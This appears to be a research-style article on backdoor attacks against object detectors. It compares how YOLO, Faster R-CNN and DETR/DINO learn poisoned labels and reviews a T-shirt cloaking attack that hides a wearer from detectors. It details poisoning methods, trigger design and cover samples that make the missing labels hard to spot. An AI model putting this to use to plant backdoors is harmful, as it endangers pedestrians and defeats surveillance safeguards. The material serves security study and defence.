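# Backdoor susceptibility of one-stage, two-stage and transformer object detectors

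## Three kinds of object detector, and what a backdoor does to one

An object detector is a neural network that finds and labels the objects in an image. Given a street photograph, it returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, robots and surveillance cameras run detectors on live video, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) counts the YOLO family among the most widely used for this. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in the network during training. It appears only when the image contains a trigger, which is a pattern or object that person chose. A backdoored detector can score well on ordinary test images but miss a pedestrian wearing a particular T-shirt.

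Most detectors belong to one of three families, summarized in *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on a backdoor attack against detectors. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, output a set of objects directly, using attention, which lets the model relate every part of the image to every other part.

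### Boxes, scores and overlap

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents a detector's output for an image x as K predictions (c, b, s), where c is the class, b the box and s the score. K varies with the image. A box is four numbers, such as the coordinates of two opposite corners.

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the box that a human annotator drew, so researchers need a measure of how close is close enough. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

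IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose a pedestrian in a photograph fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector predicts a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000. The IoU is 16,000 / 24,000 ≈ 0.67, which passes the common threshold of 0.5 but would fail a stricter one of 0.7.

Many detectors produce several candidate boxes around the same person. To remove the duplicates, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

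### One pedestrian in three networks

Each family processes the same photograph differently. Suppose the pedestrian's centre lies 700 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top.

The original YOLO, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resizes every image to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 × 7 grid. The pedestrian's centre falls in the fifth column and fourth row, so that cell is responsible for detecting the pedestrian. Every cell predicts two boxes, for a total of 98 per image. Each box has a confidence, which training pushes towards the box's IoU with the true object, or towards zero if the cell holds no object. The cell also outputs one set of class probabilities, and the final score for "person" is the class probability times the confidence. NMS then removes duplicates, which added only 2 to 3 points of accuracy in this design. Each prediction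 uses features from the whole image, so the design does not confine a trigger's influence to the cell it occupies.

Later versions of YOLO use much finer grids. Several, including YOLOv5, use anchors, which are preset boxes of various shapes that the network scores and adjusts at each location. FCOS and CenterNet are also one-stage detectors, but they predict boxes from points in the image instead of using anchors.

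Anchors come from *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which uses them in a separate first stage. A convolutional network turns the image into a coarse map of features, with roughly 60 × 40 positions for a photograph of this size. Each position has nine anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 in all. A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), scores each anchor for "object" against "not object" and shifts its edges to fit. One of the tall anchors measures about 90 × 181 pixels. Centred on the pedestrian, it has an IoU of 0.82 with the true box, so it is likely to score high. The score doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from any other kind of object. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals. At test time, Ren and colleagues sent only the 300 with the highest scores to the second stage, which predicts the class and refines the box.

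One of their experiments on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of test photographs, shows how much the ranking matters. With the top 100 proposals, the detector reached 55.1% accuracy. When they switched off the scores and drew 100 proposals at random, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but with 1,000 random proposals it hardly dropped. An object that the first stage ranks too low never reaches the classifier, so a two-stage detector has a point of failure that YOLO lacks.

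DETR, introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, uses neither anchors nor proposals. It also starts with a convolutional network, which reduces a photograph of this size to about 600 positions. A transformer encoder then updates each position with information from all the others, and its attention maps suggest that it already separates individual objects. The decoder uses 100 object queries, learned vectors that *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes as slots for the model to fill. Each query returns either one box with a class or "no object". Queries specialise in certain areas of the image and certain box sizes, but apparently not in classes, since DETR found all 24 giraffes in a composite picture when no training image had more than 13 giraffes. A query whose usual area includes the right-hand middle of the frame therefore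 detects the pedestrian, and most of the other 99 return "no object".

Queries also exchange information with each other, which is how DETR avoids reporting the same pedestrian twice. Carion and colleagues tested this by adding NMS after each decoder layer. NMS improved accuracy after the first layer, where queries cannot yet exchange information, and slightly reduced it after the last, where NMS deleted correct boxes. DINO, the transformer detector in several of the backdoor experiments, is a more accurate detector based on DETR.

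### A backdoor is not an adversarial patch

Both attacks can involve a person holding a printed picture up to a camera, and people often confuse them. The attacks differ in when the attacker acts.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) demonstrated a patch attack by optimising an image to lower a trained YOLO person detector's object score for anyone carrying it. The printed patch hid people quite well, but it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN because the optimisation had exploited the particular weights of one network. A patch attacker does not change the detector and has to use whatever odd pattern the optimisation produces.

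A backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first, then has training fit the weights to it. In the classic case, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to read stop signs as speed limits whenever a special sticker was on them. The sticker needed no optimised texture, and a plain blue square, a basketball or a garment can also serve as a trigger if the network can learn to recognise it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class adversarial patches as "evasion" and describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker has to plant the association during training and later bring the trigger to the scene.

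If a patch computed on YOLO fails on Faster R-CNN, we can infer little about whether Faster R-CNN would learn a backdoor from the same poisoned photographs.

### What the attacker wants

A classifier gives one label per image, so a backdoor in it can do little more than change that label. A detector offers more to attack. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, the first work to study backdoors in detectors systematically, distinguished these goals:

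- In a disappearance attack, the detector misses an object that carries the trigger. A car fails to register the pedestrian in front of it.
- In a misclassification attack, the object keeps its box but receives the attacker's class. Chan and colleagues imagine a security system that takes an intruder's car for an authorised person. They also tested a global version, in which one trigger in the corner of the image relabels everything in view.
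- In a generation attack, the detector reports an object where only the trigger exists. A false "person" on a motorway could make a self-driving car brake.

More recent attacks combine these. Wang and colleagues describe scene-level backdoors in which a single trigger disturbs the detection of every object in view.

Disappearance may be the hardest goal for the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note, in discussing patches, that detectors are harder to evade than classifiers because the attacker must defeat many boxes at different scales. The same applies to a trigger. If a dozen anchors overlap the pedestrian and the trigger suppresses eleven, the twelfth still yields a detection. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) treats disappearance as a special case of misclassification in which the target class is "background". This fits all the designs here, since Faster R-CNN has an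 explicit background class, DETR has "no object", and a YOLO box with uniformly low scores amounts to the same thing.

### Three routes in

Data poisoning is the backdoor attack that requires the least access. The attacker alters a small share of training images and their labels and puts the dataset online, but has no control over training. Chan and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker. Deleting an object's box from the label trains the detector to miss the object, and changing the box's class trains it to misclassify the object, though the effect of an altered label depends on the detector's training rules.

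Gu and colleagues pointed out that large networks can take weeks to train on many graphics processors, so users outsource the job to a cloud provider. A dishonest provider can change the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) as well as the data. Dunnett and colleagues give their attacker this greater control, called training control, because poisoned data alone did not reliably implant disappearance in their tests.

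Finally, the victim may download a pretrained model that already contains the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes both poisoned encoders, the feature-extracting front part of a network, and finished checkpoints whose weights someone has altered. Users rarely deploy a downloaded model as it is. They usually fine-tune it, or continue training it on their own clean images, and the backdoor has to survive that. In the sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoor survived at least in part, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average after the model was retrained for another task.

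### Counting success

Three measures recur in the experiments. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects, or of video frames, for which the attacker's intended error occurs. True detection rate (TDR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class. Mean average precision (mAP) measures ordinary accuracy. For each class, researchers plot precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found) as the score threshold varies. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean over classes. Chan and colleagues count a box as right at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while Dunnett and colleagues average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter and gives lower scores.

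ASR can mislead when one object receives two labels. Suppose a tester puts the trigger sticker on ten stop signs, and the attacker wants the detector to label them "speed limit". On the first sign, the detector returns two boxes in nearly the same place, "speed limit" with a score of 0.81 and "stop sign" with 0.64. NMS keeps both because detectors usually run it separately for each class. Five more signs also get both labels, three get only "speed limit", and the last gets only "stop sign".

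The attacker's label appears on nine of the ten signs, so the ASR is 90%. The correct label appears on seven, so the TDR is 70%, and a car that brakes for any confident "stop sign" would still brake at those seven. Clean mAP might have fallen from 55 to 54, which shows only that the backdoor barely reduced accuracy on clean images.

Dunnett and colleagues ran Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack on FCOS, using the COCO dataset of everyday photographs. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 99%, but 76% of the triggered objects also kept their true label.

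For disappearance attacks, Dunnett and colleagues count a success whenever the detector fails to report the original class, so ASR is 100% minus TDR. Detectors miss some objects even without a trigger, and unless the tester excludes those objects, a weak detector will look easier to attack than it is. mAP is not a good substitute. COCO has 80 classes, so if a backdoor made a detector miss every stop sign, cutting that class's average precision from 60 to 0, mAP would fall by only 0.75 points. Stray and duplicate boxes can also lower mAP even when no object has disappeared.

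### Does the design matter?

The three families may be similarly susceptible to backdoors because they share a good deal. For example, Carion and colleagues built DETR on ResNet-50, the same convolutional network they used for their Faster R-CNN baseline. If a detector learns to recognize a trigger in those early features, the later stages may make little difference. But ranking 20,000 anchors is a very different mechanism from having 100 queries exchange information, so a trigger would probably not subvert both equally easily.

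A detector's design matters in practice because some defences work on only one design. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes repairing a compromised detector with limited clean data as largely unexplored, and the one earlier repair method it discusses applies only to two-stage detectors. Someone who has just downloaded a YOLO or DINO model therefore has reason to ask whether a detector's design affects how easily it learns a trigger and how long the trigger lasts.

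## How training passes a poisoned label to each detector

A detector makes hundreds or thousands of predictions for a photograph that may contain three labelled objects. During training, a rule called label assignment, or matching, determines which predictions should match which object and which should be classified as background. The loss then compares each prediction with its assigned target, and the resulting gradient (the size and direction of the correction) is used to update the weights.

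A poisoned label passes through the same two steps. Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier example (100 × 200 pixels) wears the trigger T-shirt, and the attacker either changes the label from "person" to, say, "potted plant" or deletes the box. What the network learns depends on how many predictions the edit affects and how strongly the loss adjusts each one.

### Three classification losses

With cross-entropy, the detector turns its class scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. Because the sum is fixed, raising the probability of "potted plant" tends to lower that of "person".

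Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is −log p for the labelled class and −log(1 − p) for every other class. A box labelled "potted plant" can score 0.9 for both "person" and "potted plant", and only the −log(1 − p) term for "person" penalises the high "person" score.

Focal loss multiplies binary cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction approaches its target:

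FL = −(1 − q)^γ log q

Here q is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer, and γ is usually 2. The formula is meant to stop thousands of easy background predictions from outweighing a few objects. Most versions also weight the "yes" terms by 0.25 and the "no" terms by 0.75.

Faster R-CNN and the original DETR use cross-entropy, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 use binary cross-entropy, and FCOS and DINO use focal loss.

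### One-stage detectors

YOLOv3 predicts boxes on three grids. For a 416 × 416 pixel image, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the YOLO family, gives the grid sizes as 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52, with three anchors at every position. That makes 10,647 predictions, each with an objectness score for whether the box contains an object and a separate score for every class.

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) assigns each labelled object to the one anchor that overlaps it most. Of its nine anchor shapes, the 156 × 198 pixel anchor fits the pedestrian best, with an IoU of about 0.64. The prediction from that anchor gets an objectness target of 1 and the class "person". Other predictions that overlap the pedestrian by more than 0.5 get no loss, and the rest get an objectness target of 0 and no class loss. The 0.5 threshold varies in practice, and *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*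 (2018) gives 0.7 for the implementation it describes.

If the attacker changes the class, the chosen prediction keeps its objectness target of 1, but training raises its "potted plant" score and lowers its "person" score. Neighbouring predictions in the ignored zone add nothing to the loss, so this image does not directly lower their "person" scores.

Deleting the box affects many more predictions. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) describes a rule under which every unassigned anchor learns to predict "no object". Without a labelled box, the ignored zone disappears too, so every prediction on the pedestrian gets an objectness target of 0. Training does not correct the class scores, so the network could still score the pedestrian high for "person" but not report them, because low objectness lowers the final score.

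YOLOv5 matches an object to an anchor if the anchor's width and height are each within a factor of four of the object's. Ultralytics, which maintains YOLOv5, says in its documentation that it widened the range of a predicted centre from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 1.5), measured in grid cells, so a cell can predict an object whose centre lies slightly outside it. *yolov5核心代码理解*, a Chinese commentary on the source code, quotes the lines that use this range to match each object in its own cell and the two nearest neighbouring cells, which adds positive examples and speeds up training.

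The standard YOLOv5 models start from the same nine anchor shapes as YOLOv3. Five of them pass the shape test for our pedestrian, and YOLOv5 assigns each one in three grid cells, so the pedestrian's label applies to 15 predictions. If the attacker changes the class, all 15 get the target "potted plant". Deleting the box makes all 15 background, again through the objectness score.

FCOS assigns objects to locations instead of anchors. A location inside a labelled box predicts the object in that box if the object's size suits the feature map. The common PyTorch version accepts only locations near the centre of the box. On a map with one location every 16 pixels, about nine locations qualify. Changing the box's class gives these locations the wrong class, and deleting the box gives them a target of 0 for every class.

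An exception occurs when the pedestrian stands in front of a labelled bus, because some of the same locations may also lie near the centre of the bus. Once the pedestrian's box is gone, FCOS assigns those locations to the bus and learns to predict "bus" there instead of background. An attacker who deletes boxes from crowded photographs therefore produces less consistent training targets than one who uses photographs of empty streets.

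### Faster R-CNN's two stages

Ren and colleagues label an RPN anchor positive if its IoU with a labelled object exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that object. Any other anchor is negative if its IoU is below 0.3 for every labelled object, and the remaining anchors do not affect training. The RPN's classification loss is cross-entropy over two classes, "object" and "not object".

In a two-stage detector, changing a label from "person" to "potted plant" does not affect the first stage, since both are objects. The false label affects the second stage, where proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box usually take its class. Because this stage is trained with cross-entropy, a single proposal cannot score high for both classes. Two proposals on the same pedestrian can still receive different classes, and one that cuts off most of the trigger T-shirt may be classified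 as "person".

Deleting the pedestrian's box affects both stages. Anchors on the pedestrian become negatives for the RPN, unless they overlap another labelled object too much. Any proposal that still covers the pedestrian becomes a background example for the classifier.

One published attack shrinks the box to zero width and height instead of deleting it. The effect is different because the RPN gives every labelled box at least one positive anchor, however poor the overlap. When Dunnett and colleagues retested this attack, they saw duplicate detections and phantom boxes near the targets, and suspected the zero-size labels were the cause.

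### How often the RPN samples an unlabelled person

In Ren and colleagues' design, the RPN trains on only 256 anchors drawn at random from each image. At most half are positive, and negatives make up any shortfall. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* that this sampling is why Faster R-CNN largely resisted a T-shirt backdoor that three one-stage detectors learned. An unlabelled person counts as background, and the random draw often leaves out the anchors on that person.

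Their Faster R-CNN used images of 600 × 600 pixels, which gives about 12,000 anchors. Suppose 20 of them cover the unlabelled person. The expected number in the sample is

20 × 256 / 12,000 ≈ 0.43

and in about 65% of passes over the image the sample contains none of the 20. YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 scores all 10,647 predictions in every pass.

These odds are too low if the implementation follows the original paper closely. Ren and colleagues also discard anchors that cross the edge of the image, which in their example cuts 20,000 anchors to about 6,000. If the same share is kept here, 3,600 anchors remain. The expected number rises to 1.4, and the sample misses the person in about 23% of passes.

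A more serious problem with the explanation is that drawing negatives at random does not reduce the 20 anchors' average share of the negative loss. They make up 0.17% of the 12,000 anchors and, over many passes, about 0.17% of the sampled negatives. In YOLOv3, 20 of the 10,647 predictions would be almost the same share, 0.19%.

Sampling changes the balance between labelled and unlabelled people. About four anchors overlap our pedestrian by more than 0.7. When the pedestrian has a label, all four normally enter the sample, because few images have close to 128 positive anchors. A labelled person therefore contributes about four "object" terms per pass, while an unlabelled person contributes 0.43 "background" terms on average. In YOLOv3, a labelled person contributes one "object" term, while an unlabelled person with 20 predictions on them contributes 20 "background" terms. (Some implementations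 reweight these terms, which would change the ratio.) The sampling explanation is therefore plausible if it refers to this imbalance. Missing the person in a given pass matters less, because training visits the same image many times.

The RPN's sampling explains at most the first stage. Ren and colleagues train the second stage on about 2,000 proposals per image, which cluster on things that look like objects. If the RPN still scores a person highly, that person may attract dozens of proposals, all now labeled "background". One would expect the classifier to learn from these proposals, and the RPN's sampling does not explain why it would fail to.

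### DETR and DINO

DETR has no overlap thresholds. For each training image, an algorithm called Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing of labelled objects and queries with the lowest total cost. For an object with class c and box b, the cost of pairing it with query j is

cost = −pⱼ(c) + 5 · L₁(b, bⱼ) + 2 · (1 − GIoU(b, bⱼ))

where pⱼ(c) is the probability that the query gives to the labelled class, L₁ is the total difference between the box coordinates (as fractions of the image size), and GIoU is a version of IoU that also reflects how far apart two boxes are when they do not touch. Queries without a partner get the target "no object".

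Suppose a DETR query already finds a pedestrian and gives "person" a probability of 0.95, and the attacker changes the pedestrian's label to "potted plant". Early in training on the poisoned data, no query gives "potted plant" a high probability there, so the box terms determine the match, and the same query is still matched to the pedestrian. Cross-entropy then raises the query's probability for "potted plant" and lowers it for "person". If a different query is matched instead, the first query's target becomes "no object", which also lowers its probability for "person". DETR leaves no query out of the classification loss, so one of these two corrections always applies.

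The DETR experiment in *DETOUR* changed the class of every object in a poisoned image to "person" and left the boxes unchanged. The box terms in the matching cost were therefore still lowest for the queries whose predicted boxes fitted the objects best.

If the attacker deletes the pedestrian's box, the query that would have matched it is trained to predict "no object". Carion and colleagues gave that class a tenth of the normal weight because most queries in any image match no object. Suppose a photograph shows seven people, one of whom wears the trigger, and the detector has 100 queries. With all seven people labelled, the weights add up to 7 + 93 × 0.1 = 16.3, and the triggered person's query has 1/16.3, or about 6%, of the total. After the deletion, the weights add up to 6 + 94 × 0.1 = 15.4, and the same query has 0.1/15.4, or about 0.65%. The deletion cuts the query's share to roughly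 a ninth, but that is still larger than the share of 20 anchors among 12,000.

DINO keeps the Hungarian matching but usually has 900 queries, and it uses focal loss instead of cross-entropy. It has no separate "no object" class, so an unmatched query gets a target of 0 for every class.

DINO also adds denoising queries, which it uses only during training. The training code takes each labelled box, shifts and resizes it slightly, sometimes replaces its class with a random one, and feeds the result to the decoder as an extra query. The decoder is trained to recover the original box and class. For a second set of queries with larger shifts, it is trained to predict "no object". Denoising queries skip the matching because each one is already tied to the label it came from.

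A changed label produces several denoising queries that all have "potted plant" as their target, so the false class reaches more than the one matched query. This extra training signal may be weak, because most of these queries already contain the attacker's class and the decoder can partly copy it. A deleted label produces no denoising queries, so a disappearance attack gains nothing from them. Every correctly labelled person still produces them, which gives the detector extra training in detecting people.

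### The explanation from matching and loss

Dunnett and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why the designs differ. They group DINO with YOLO as designs that match each object to one prediction, and Faster R-CNN with FCOS as designs that match it to several. With one-to-one matching, they argue, the whole classification loss for a relabelled object falls on one prediction, and training suppresses the true class there. With several matches, the loss is spread over overlapping predictions. Suppressing the true class in one of them has little effect if it remains in another, which would explain the double labels described earlier.

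They argue that disappearance is harder because a very large number of ordinary background predictions dilute the gradient from the poisoned ones. The loss also affects the difficulty, since binary cross-entropy in YOLO keeps penalising even a modest score for the original class, whereas focal loss reduces the penalty once a prediction is easy to classify.

They class YOLO as one-to-one, which is fair for YOLOv3 but wrong for YOLOv5, the version they tested. By the rules above, YOLOv5 matches our pedestrian with 15 predictions. A later paper from the same group, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, says that dense detectors may match several anchors or locations to one object, and it classes YOLOv5 with FCOS as a detector that assigns by geometry. Yet in their traffic-sign tests, relabelling replaced the true class about as well on YOLOv5 as on DINO, so matching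 several predictions to one object evidently does not prevent a clean replacement.

Spreading the poisoned label across locations also may not matter. The nine FCOS locations on a pedestrian share the same convolutional weights, so nine small corrections in the same direction can add up to one large correction. Spreading would matter if the locations responded differently to the trigger, for example if some lay too far from the T-shirt to detect it. Those locations could then still predict "person" whatever the others had learned.

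Suppose a prediction for the triggered object still has some score for "person", but the target is 0 because the attacker changed the class or deleted the box. We can check the argument about the loss by comparing the gradients that each loss sends back to the underlying class score. The table gives these gradients with γ = 2 and without the 0.75 weight.

| Score for "person" | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss |
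|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |

When a detector confidently detects a person whose poisoned label is background, focal loss does not down-weight the error. At a score of 0.9, it corrects the detector slightly more strongly than binary cross-entropy does. At 0.3, its correction is only about a quarter as strong as that of binary cross-entropy, and at 0.1 it is almost zero. A detector trained with focal loss could therefore settle on a high score for "potted plant" and a low score for "person" that is still above the reporting threshold. This is a reasonable explanation for double labels, and Dunnett and colleagues seem to be right on this point.

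The same numbers are evidence against dilution, at least for detectors with focal loss. If 10,000 easy background predictions each have a score of 0.01, their gradients under binary cross-entropy add up to 100, compared with 0.9 for one confident prediction on the triggered person. Under focal loss, the background gradients add up to only 0.03, compared with 1.1 for the prediction on the person. Dilution should therefore have very little effect on FCOS. Yet deleting boxes worked poorly on FCOS and very well on DINO, although both use focal loss. The number of predictions might matter in some other way, since DINO has only 900 queries. But YOLOv3 has more than 10,000 predictions, and Ma and colleagues easily trained it to miss people.

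If one-to-one matching concentrates the loss, relabelling should reliably remove the original class from DINO's predictions. It mostly did on traffic signs, but on COCO, DINO kept the true label for more than half of the triggered objects, a larger share than Faster R-CNN did.

The group's own attack, BadDet+, provides some indirect support. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever a prediction overlaps a triggered object and still scores high for the original class. Varying the strength of this penalty from 0.001 to 10 had little effect on the results for FCOS and DINO. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 were more sensitive, and Dunnett and colleagues think this is probably because neither uses focal loss. But these two detectors also differ from FCOS and DINO in many other ways.

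### Changing one factor at a time

Comparing detectors cannot isolate the effect of the matching or the loss, because both change along with the network and the training recipe. A better experiment would train DINO twice on the same poisoned images, once with Hungarian matching and once with overlap-based matching, or train FCOS with binary cross-entropy in place of focal loss.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* comes close to the first of these. It replaces DINO's Hungarian matching with a rule that matches every prediction whose IoU with the object exceeds 0.5, and changes nothing else. This made the paper's defence work considerably better. The paper explains that Hungarian matching takes class scores into account, so altering a prediction's class can cause the object to be matched to a different query, and the next correction then acts on the wrong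 query. However, the researchers changed the matching only while searching for image perturbations to repair a compromised detector. They did not test whether the original backdoor would have been easier or harder to implant.

Two other experiments change several things at once. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker control over training, Faster R-CNN learned the T-shirt backdoor after all. They turned the positive anchors on the triggered person into negatives, which is directly relevant to the sampling explanation, but they also added a new loss on the features, so either change could explain the success. The BadDet+ penalty also changes the loss, and it applies to every overlapping prediction, matched or not. It worked on all four detectors, which suggests that all of the designs can learn disappearance and that the ordinary training signal is what limits the attack.

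Swapping one part can also damage a detector. Redmon and Farhadi tried focal loss in YOLOv3 and lost about 2 points of mAP. They guessed that most predictions already had no class loss because YOLOv3 scores objectness separately, but they weren't sure. They also tried a pair of overlap thresholds like those in Faster R-CNN and could not get good results. Anyone who runs the cleaner experiment will have to check that the altered detector still works on ordinary images, because a lower attack success rate might only mean that it learns everything less well.

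### YOLOv10, with both kinds of matching

Newer YOLO models make the groups even harder to separate. Ultralytics now recommends YOLO26 for new projects, so results on YOLOv5 are for an older design. YOLOv10, from 2024, is the most useful case because it trains with one-to-many and one-to-one matching at the same time.

The detector has two output heads on the same features. The first matches each labelled object with up to ten predictions, and the second matches it with one. Both rank the candidates by their overlap with the object and their score for the labelled class, so the second head's single match tends to be among the best in the first. The classification loss is binary cross-entropy. At test time the detector normally uses only the second head and needs no NMS.

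A changed label therefore pushes up to ten predictions in the one-to-many head towards "potted plant", and one prediction in the one-to-one head. A deleted label trains both heads to treat the pedestrian as background. In the released code, the gradient from the one-to-one head stops before the shared layers, so only one-to-many training shapes the features used to recognise the T-shirt. The output a user sees comes from the one-to-one head.

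This makes YOLOv10 convenient for testing the matching explanation. A researcher could poison one model and run both heads, which use the same features and type of loss, on the same triggered photographs. If one-to-one matching helps to remove the original class, the one-to-one head should have the lower true detection rate. The researcher would have to count detections before and after NMS, since NMS normally filters only the output of the one-to-many head.

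## One T-shirt trigger tested on four detectors

The sampling explanation comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues used a T-shirt as the trigger for a cloaking attack, which makes a detector miss whoever is wearing the shirt. They bought it for about $3.50 from Pinduoduo, a Chinese online retailer. The shirt is blue with a cartoon bear on the front. They wanted the attack to require both the color and the bear, so that the detector would still find people in a red bear shirt or a plain blue one.

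The team first posted results for one-stage detectors in January 2022, in the preprint *Dangerous Cloaking*. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later paper on backdoor attacks, credits the team with the first demonstration of a T-shirt as a physical trigger for object detectors. The full study appeared at the security conference ASIA CCS in August 2025, when the newest YOLO model it tested, YOLOv4, was five years old.

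### The poisoned photographs

Three volunteers wore the trigger shirt and its black and yellow versions in videos shot indoors and outdoors. Ma and colleagues cut the videos into still images and drew a box around every person except the one in the trigger shirt. They added 50 images taken in poor light and at long distances to the resulting 502 poisoned images, then mixed them all with 14,041 ordinary training photographs from PASCAL VOC. They put the poisoned share at about 3%, but it is 3.5% without the extra 50 images and 3.8% with them.

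People in the black and yellow shirts kept their bounding boxes. These correctly labelled near-matches, called cover samples, teach the detector not to ignore someone because of the bear alone. A reviewer might not notice the missing boxes, since one unlabelled person in a busy frame looks like an annotator's mistake.

When Ma and colleagues added the 50 extra images to YOLOv3's training data, its average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 85.9% to 97.9%. On one video of a crowded basketball court, it rose from 58% to 100%. But they tested both versions on the same videos, and the first version's failures may have guided their choice of extra images. The 97.9% average could therefore be somewhat too high for other kinds of scene.

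### The test videos

The researchers shot 17 main test videos on an iPhone 11, each in one continuous take, totalling about 11,400 frames. They filmed in offices, a corridor, open outdoor areas, the entrance to an underground car park and an outdoor basketball court with more than ten people. The person wearing the trigger shirt was up to 10 metres from the camera and sometimes turned or walked out of shadow into daylight. None of the wearers appeared in the training images.

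Here ASR is the share of frames in which the detector fails to put a box on the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a badly placed box counts as a success for the attacker. The test uses 11,400 frames from 17 videos, but neighbouring frames are almost identical at 60 frames per second, so the number of videos is a better guide to the sample size.

Ma and colleagues don't say whether their ASR counts frames in which the bear is hidden. In video 2 the wearer makes a full turn, and in video 5 the camera moves from behind the wearer to the front, so the bear is out of sight for part of each. They write that the detectors find the wearer when the bear is hidden, yet they report an ASR of 100% for CenterNet on both videos. Both statements can be true only if they left those frames out of the count.

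### Three detectors lost the wearer and one did not

The table gives the average ASR for each setting, in per cent. It leaves out video 14, a control in which the bear is never visible.

| Setting (number of videos) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | Faster R-CNN, training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3) | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 4.0 | 89.2 |
| Corridor (1) | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 1.6 | 98.7 |
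| Moving camera (1) | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 3.8 | 97.4 |
| Open outdoor areas (5) | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 95.0 |
| Car park entrance (3) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58.4 | 100 |
| Basketball court (3) | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 3.0 | 88.5 |
| All 16 videos | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 14.3 | 94.0 |

With poisoned data alone, the three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in nearly every frame. The attack was least effective in the indoor videos, where its success rate fell to 83% against YOLOv3 in one and 87% against YOLOv4 in another. Ma and colleagues blame the poor light. They also filmed two short videos in a crowded cafeteria, where the other people did not know about the experiment. All three detectors missed the wearer in every frame, even though the wearer was less than 4 metres away and almost facing the camera.

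Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the backdoor. On the VOC test photographs, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 86.2 to 86.1, CenterNet's barely changed, and YOLOv4's rose by about a point. The average precision for "person" changed by less than a point in each, so checking that class specifically would not have revealed the backdoor either.

Faster R-CNN, trained with the same poisoned data, had an average ASR of 14.26%, but two videos raised that average well above its typical result. It missed the wearer in 89% of frames in video 11 and 81% in video 12, while its average ASR over the other 14 videos was 4.2%.

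Videos 11, 12 and 13 all show people walking up a dark ramp into daylight at the car park entrance, but the ASR on video 13 was only 5%. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. The backdoor may have partly formed and become active only in certain conditions, or Faster R-CNN may be bad at finding dim figures on that ramp. Running a clean Faster R-CNN on the same videos would help to separate these explanations, but the study gives no such baseline. The YOLOv3 results slightly favour a partial backdoor. Before the researchers added the 50 extra images, its ASR was also lowest on video 13, at 70%, compared with 83% on video 11 and almost 100% on video 12, perhaps because the bear was harder to make out in video 13.

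The lack of a clean baseline matters less for the other 14 videos. Faster R-CNN found the wearer in at least 88% of frames in each, and usually in more than 95%, so the scenes were not difficult enough to explain why the one-stage detectors missed the same person.

### Other colours and other logos

A detector could achieve a high ASR by failing to detect anyone wearing blue or anyone with a picture of a bear on their chest. The control tests mostly rule this out for the one-stage detectors.

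In one test, five students stood together in the same style of shirt, one in blue and four in other colours, and took turns wearing the blue one. CenterNet missed whoever wore blue and detected the others. Two of the other colours had not appeared in the training images, so CenterNet had learned a more general rule about colour from the black and yellow cover samples. The trigger shirt still worked when worn back to front, as long as the bear was visible.

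Video 14 tested the opposite case, with people walking away from the camera so that the blue was visible but the bear was not. The backdoored detector missed the wearer in 5 of 661 frames (0.75%).

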